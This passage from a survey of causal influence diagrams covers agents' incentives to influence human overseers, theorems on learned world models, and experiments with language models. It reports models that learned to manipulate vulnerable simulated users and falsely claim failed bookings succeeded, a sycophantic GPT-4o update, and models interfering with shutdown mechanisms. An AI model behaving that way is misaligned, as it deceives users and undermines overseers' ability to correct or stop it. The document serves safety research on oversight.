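- the agent pursues the objective written in the utility node
- the agent's own model of the world matches the graph.

### One missing arrow

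Suppose the designer has an independent monitor, instead of the agent, report every fault to the overseer. The agent still sends routine messages to the overseer's manager, and can make each one plain or urgent. An urgent message reduces the agent's reward by 1. The designer knows the manager sometimes presses the overseer for results, so draws an arrow from the manager to the order. The designer assumes the manager ignores the agent's messages, so draws no arrow from the message to the manager.

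The manager reads the agent's messages and, after an urgent one, presses the overseer, who then lets half of the faulty runs continue. The diagram has no path from the agent's message to the overseer's order, so it implies that the agent cannot have a control incentive on the order.

| | Plain message | Urgent message | Agent's choice | Control incentive on the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagram without the arrow | 6 | 5 | plain | none |
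| Diagram with the arrow | 6 | 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 | urgent | 7 − 5 = 2 |

The human's expected payoff falls from 6 to 0.6 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 2. The soundness proof is still correct because it covers only models that fit the diagram, and this situation does not fit it.

A missing arrow can make a system look safe when it isn't, so a cautious designer should draw any arrow they are unsure about, even though an unnecessary one can cause a false alarm. But if they draw every conceivable arrow, the overseer's order will be on a path to the reward in almost every system, and they will no longer be able to use the graph to rule out an incentive.

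Some designs are less affected by this mistake than others. A path-specific objective that holds the order at its default value overrides every arrow into the order, including those the designer forgot. The urgent message then scores 5 and the plain one 6. The protection fails if the manager can restart stopped runs without the overseer, because this route bypasses the order. If an urgent message leads the manager to restart half of the stopped runs, the message scores 7 again.

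### How close to optimal the agent must be

We can rule out a control incentive without assuming that the agent is capable, but we need that assumption to predict that an agent will act on one. How capable the agent must be depends on how much it stands to gain.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, gives a formula for choices between two options. If the options are worth u<sub>L</sub> and u<sub>R</sub>, and the agent picks the worse one with probability w, it falls short of the best possible value by the fraction

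δ = w · |u<sub>L</sub> − u<sub>R</sub>| / max{u<sub>L</sub>, u<sub>R</sub>}.

Nayebi states this for probabilities of success, but the algebra also works for positive payoffs. In the original reporting example, slanting is worth 8 and frankness 6, so δ is w × 2/8. An agent within 5% of the optimum therefore reports frankly at most 20% of the time. If slanting reduced the payoff by 2.9 instead of 1, it would be worth 6.1, and an agent that always reported frankly would be within 2% of the optimum, so the designer could not infer which report an agent writes from knowing that it is nearly optimal.

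### Which objective the agent pursues

Training favours behaviour that earned reward, and more than one objective may fit that behaviour. In the reporting example, a run continues exactly when the report is "clear", so an agent that wants continued runs and an agent that wants "clear" reports for their own sake would both slant their reports. If the overseer stopped reading the reports and let every run continue, the first agent would have no reason to slant them, but the second would keep doing so. A diagram with the designer's reward in the utility node predicts only the first agent's response.

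Describing a reward to a system does not make that reward its objective. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) tested two language models on 60 tasks with checkable results, for 240 runs in total. Describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62). A policy that changed the resources available to the models raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 0.60 to 1.00. The null result is weak evidence, since the models may already have been performing as well as they could, but it is a reason not to treat the reward described in a prompt as the agent's utility node in a diagram.

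### Finding decisions and goals by experiment

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose using interventions to find which variables are decisions and which are utilities. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

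Their example is a mouse on a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Choosing right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left finds it with probability 0.3. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has time to learn this, the mouse changes its policy. It also does so if the ice starts sending it the wrong way most of the time.

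To record these responses, Kenton and colleagues give every variable a second node, its *mechanism*, which determines how the variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's policy. Experimenters vary one other mechanism, hold the rest fixed apart from the policy, and see whether the policy changes. The agent must be able to adapt to each change, for example by retraining.

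Two further tests identify the agent's goals, called utilities, and its decisions. A variable is a utility if the agent's policy still responds to changes in the variable's mechanism after experimenters remove the variable's effects. The mouse ignores changes in the ice once its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, so its position is only a means to the cheese. A variable is a decision if its mechanism adapts to a utility but stops adapting once the variable has no effects.

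Kenton and colleagues suggest that this kind of adaptation can test for goal-directed influence. To apply the test to the reporting agent, a designer could change how the overseer responds to reports, retrain the agent and see whether its reports change. They would not change if the agent wants "clear" reports. If they do change, the designer could make the reward independent of the order and repeat the test. An agent that wants continued runs would then stop adapting its reports to the overseer.

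Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. One is that every agent chooses optimally in every situation after every intervention, so checking the diagram also depends on assuming optimality. Another is that experimenters can make any variable depend on its causes in any way they like, which is feasible in a simulation but much harder when the variable is a person's trust.

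The procedure also takes the list of variables as given. It would find the arrow from the agent's messages to the manager if both were listed, but it would miss the arrow if the messages were left out, because no experiment would vary them. Leaving out a utility causes a different error, because the variables that affect it then look like utilities. For example, without a node for the reward, the reporting agent would appear to value the overseer's permission for its own sake.

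### What counts as the agent

By this definition, a trained policy with fixed parameters is generally not an agent, because it will not adapt if its actions start to have different effects. Kenton and colleagues treat the training process as the agent, since retraining in a changed environment would produce a different policy. They apply the same reasoning to a thermostat. It would keep switching a heater that had started to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do that. A language model is a less clear case, because its behaviour can change when a prompt describes a new situation.

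The training process can also create an incentive that the diagram does not show. Kenton and colleagues return to the recommender rewarded for clicks predicted from a user's original opinions. Its diagram shows no control incentive on the user's changed opinions. However, engineers commonly fit such predictors to past clicks, which already reflect how recommendations changed people's opinions. If people began to respond differently to recommendations, the fitted predictor would change, and so would the recommendations that receive the most reward. The system would then be adapting to its influence on people, as the definition of goal-directed influence requires.

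Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier analysis was probably about another kind of predictor, but the diagram is the same for both. They conclude that designers can trust the graphical criterion only when no mechanism apart from the agents' policies responds to another mechanism.

Many language models have a similar structure, because developers train them using a reward model fitted to people's ratings. Suppose past overseers approved 90% of slanted reports and 60% of frank ones. A reward model fitted to those approvals would score slanted reports higher, even if no overseer took part in the new agent's training and the diagram had no arrow from an overseer's decision to the agent's reward.

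The procedure can also fail in situations that matter for oversight. When a robot and a human have the same utility, as in an assistance game, the procedure attributes all their decisions to one agent. It also misses influence that works through another agent's policy. Suppose an agent's individual reports never affect its reward, but its habitual frankness persuades the overseer to trust it with better tasks. The reward then depends on the agent's policy without depending on any single report. Kenton and colleagues leave open which systems would learn to use this kind of influence.

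### What a capable agent must have learned

An incentive in the designer's diagram may not affect an agent's behaviour if the agent does not know that its report affects the overseer. Several theorems give conditions under which an agent must have learned how its environment works.

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that if an agent chooses well after a wide range of changes to its environment, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of everything that affects its utility.

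The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent labels runs "faulty" or "sound" and earns 1 for each correct label. Runs are faulty with probability 0.4, so it answers "sound". Experimenters then choose a fraction m of all runs at random, make those runs faulty, and tell the agent what m is. The chance of a fault becomes m + (1 − m) × 0.4, which reaches one half when m is 1/6. An observer who sees the agent switch to "faulty" at m = 1/6 can calculate the original fault rate of 0.4 without examining any runs.

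For an agent that is only approximately optimal, the reconstructed probabilities contain errors, and weak causal links may be missing. When the agent's shortfall is small, the errors grow in proportion to it. A few finely tuned environments are exceptions, such as one where a variable changes the spread of the outcomes but not their average. *Math for AI safety*, a 2026 survey for mathematicians, contrasts such an agent with a thermostat, which achieves its target only while the mechanisms around it stay the same.

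Richens and Everitt's theorem does not cover the overseer problem because it assumes that the agent's decision does not affect its utility through the environment. That assumption holds for labelling runs but not for an agent whose report changes an order that then changes its reward. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions affect their surroundings, such as a robot that moves through a factory and transforms products. It also identifies conditions under which one robust agent is enough to recover the full causal model.

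These results make omitted arrows more worrying. An agent that keeps performing well when the manager's habits change must have learned how the manager affects its reward, even if the designer left that route out of the diagram. A more robust agent is therefore less likely to miss a route that the designer missed.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace adaptation to changed environments with success at many goals. Their agent might have to repair a machine or else find an engineer, and its choice between the two reveals which it is more likely to achieve. By posing many such choices, an observer can estimate the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another. For an agent that handles goals with up to n steps, and whose chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, the error of the estimate is at most

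√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Suppose P, the chance that a run continues after a slanted report, is 0.9, and δ is 0.1. The error in the estimate of P is then at most 0.1 for goals of up to 21 steps and about 0.03 for goals of up to 201 steps. If P is 0.01 instead, the bound for 21 steps is 0.033, more than three times P. An agent can therefore be competent without knowing about rare events, and an overseer's order to stop may be a rare event.

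Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing about these probabilities can be inferred from the choices of an agent that considers only the next step, even if it is optimal. Such an agent could do its job without any model of what the overseer will do later. That fits the aim of short-horizon training, although an agent may still have learned such a model in some other way.

Their theorem requires a finite environment with fixed rules, in which the agent can reach every state from every other and can see the whole state. But an agent cannot see what its overseer believes. Nayebi relaxes the requirement that the agent see the whole state, along with the requirements that it succeed at every goal and never act at random, and shows that an agent that does well on average at suitable prediction tasks must remember whatever distinguishes histories with different likely outcomes. This result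 covers only distinctions that the tasks test, so the agent need not keep track of what its overseer believes if no task depends on it.

Nayebi also shows that an agent can know the effect of every action and still be unable to answer counterfactual questions. Suppose the reporting agent knows that runs continue with probability 0.6 after a frank report and 0.9 after a slanted one. Slanting might change 30% of orders, all from "stop" to "continue". Or it might change 50%, with 40% going from "stop" to "continue" and 10% from "continue" to "stop". The average gain through the order is 3 in both cases, but the impact incentive, which counts changed orders, differs.

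Carey raises this problem in the limitations chapter of his thesis. His definitions of response, control and impact incentives compare outcomes that cannot occur together, so measuring the strength of these incentives requires either further assumptions or new definitions that are easier to test. He adds that real systems do not adapt to every change in their environment and so may lack a full causal model. Even if a system has one, it may be spread over millions of weights, where designers cannot easily read or edit it. This matters for path-specific objectives because they require either the agent's model of its influence or a separate estimate of what would happen without that influence.

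### Experiments with language models

The theorems do not show that any particular language model tries to influence people's decisions. In Ward and colleagues' "banana" test, the instructions told GPT-4 to get the user to say the word, and GPT-4 stopped hinting at it once the user had said it. This is evidence that GPT-4 was trying to influence what the user did, but it was pursuing a goal it had been assigned, so the test does not show an incentive acquired from its reward.

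Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested how fully models use their abilities in pursuit of a goal. They measured each model's abilities on small subtasks, estimated how well it would do on a larger task if it used those abilities fully, and compared the estimate with its actual performance. The tasks involved gathering information, thinking hard and carrying out plans. Most models fell short of what their abilities allowed, and prompts meant to motivate them had only a moderate effect. A model may therefore fail to act on an incentive even when it is able to. The tasks did not involve an overseer's decision, so they provide no direct evidence about models influencing people.

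Training on user feedback comes closer to the reporting example. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models to earn good ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a model that helped users make bookings learned to claim success when a booking had failed. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving appropriately with the rest. Further safety training and filtering by other models helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

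Here the person's decision is the rating, which lies on the path from the model's reply to its reward. The models manipulated the users whose ratings improved as a result and mostly left the others alone, which suggests that training responded to the effect on the rating. This does not show whether a trained model represents the rating as its aim or has only learned to treat certain users differently. The users were simulated, and none could stop the model.

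A commercial system later showed a milder effect. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made it excessively flattering. OpenAI said the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that together they had weakened the signal that limited flattery. The episode therefore does not show how much the ratings alone contributed.

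In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave models a series of simple problems and warned them partway through that they would be shut down before finishing. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism, in up to 97% of trials under certain conditions, and some did so even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The rate depended heavily on how the instructions were worded and where they appeared.

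Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, argued that the models faced two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown. When the researchers told the models clearly that accepting the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared in the models they tested. Ambiguous instructions therefore explain much of the resistance without any drive for self-preservation, although Schlatter and colleagues found that some models still resisted when given clearer instructions.

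In Carey and Everitt's terms, both experiments test obedience at D2. An automatic mechanism had already started the shutdown, and no person was still deciding whether to order it. A model that interferes then has disobeyed without influencing an overseer's decision. The results are therefore evidence about whether S follows H, but not about whether the agent has an incentive to change H.

A direct test would keep the task and instructions the same and vary only whether the overseer's order depends on the model's report. If the model slanted its reports only when they affected the order, the designer would have good evidence that it was slanting them to influence the order. *MONA*'s loan experiment had some of these features, but its monitor and decision-maker were programs rather than people.

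### Few applications to deployed agents

Carey wrote in 2024 that only a handful of projects had used incentive concepts in practical experiments. He thought one reason was that designers need to know a lot about a system's environment to apply the graphical criteria. He recommended starting from a safety problem and using the criteria where they help, instead of developing new incentive concepts and then looking for applications.

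Work from 2026 that uses the diagrams is still mainly theoretical. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses them to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) develops a related formal framework for decisions. Su discusses personal agents that already have their own accounts, mailboxes and long-term memories, but mentions causal influence diagrams only as earlier work and does not draw one for these agents. There appears to be no published study from 2026 that draws the diagram of a deployed or frontier agent, derives the agent's incentive to influence an overseer, and checks that prediction against the agent's behaviour.

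Such a study would first have to address arrows missing from the diagram. An agent with its own mailbox can write to many people, and the designer would need to find out which of them can sway the overseer.
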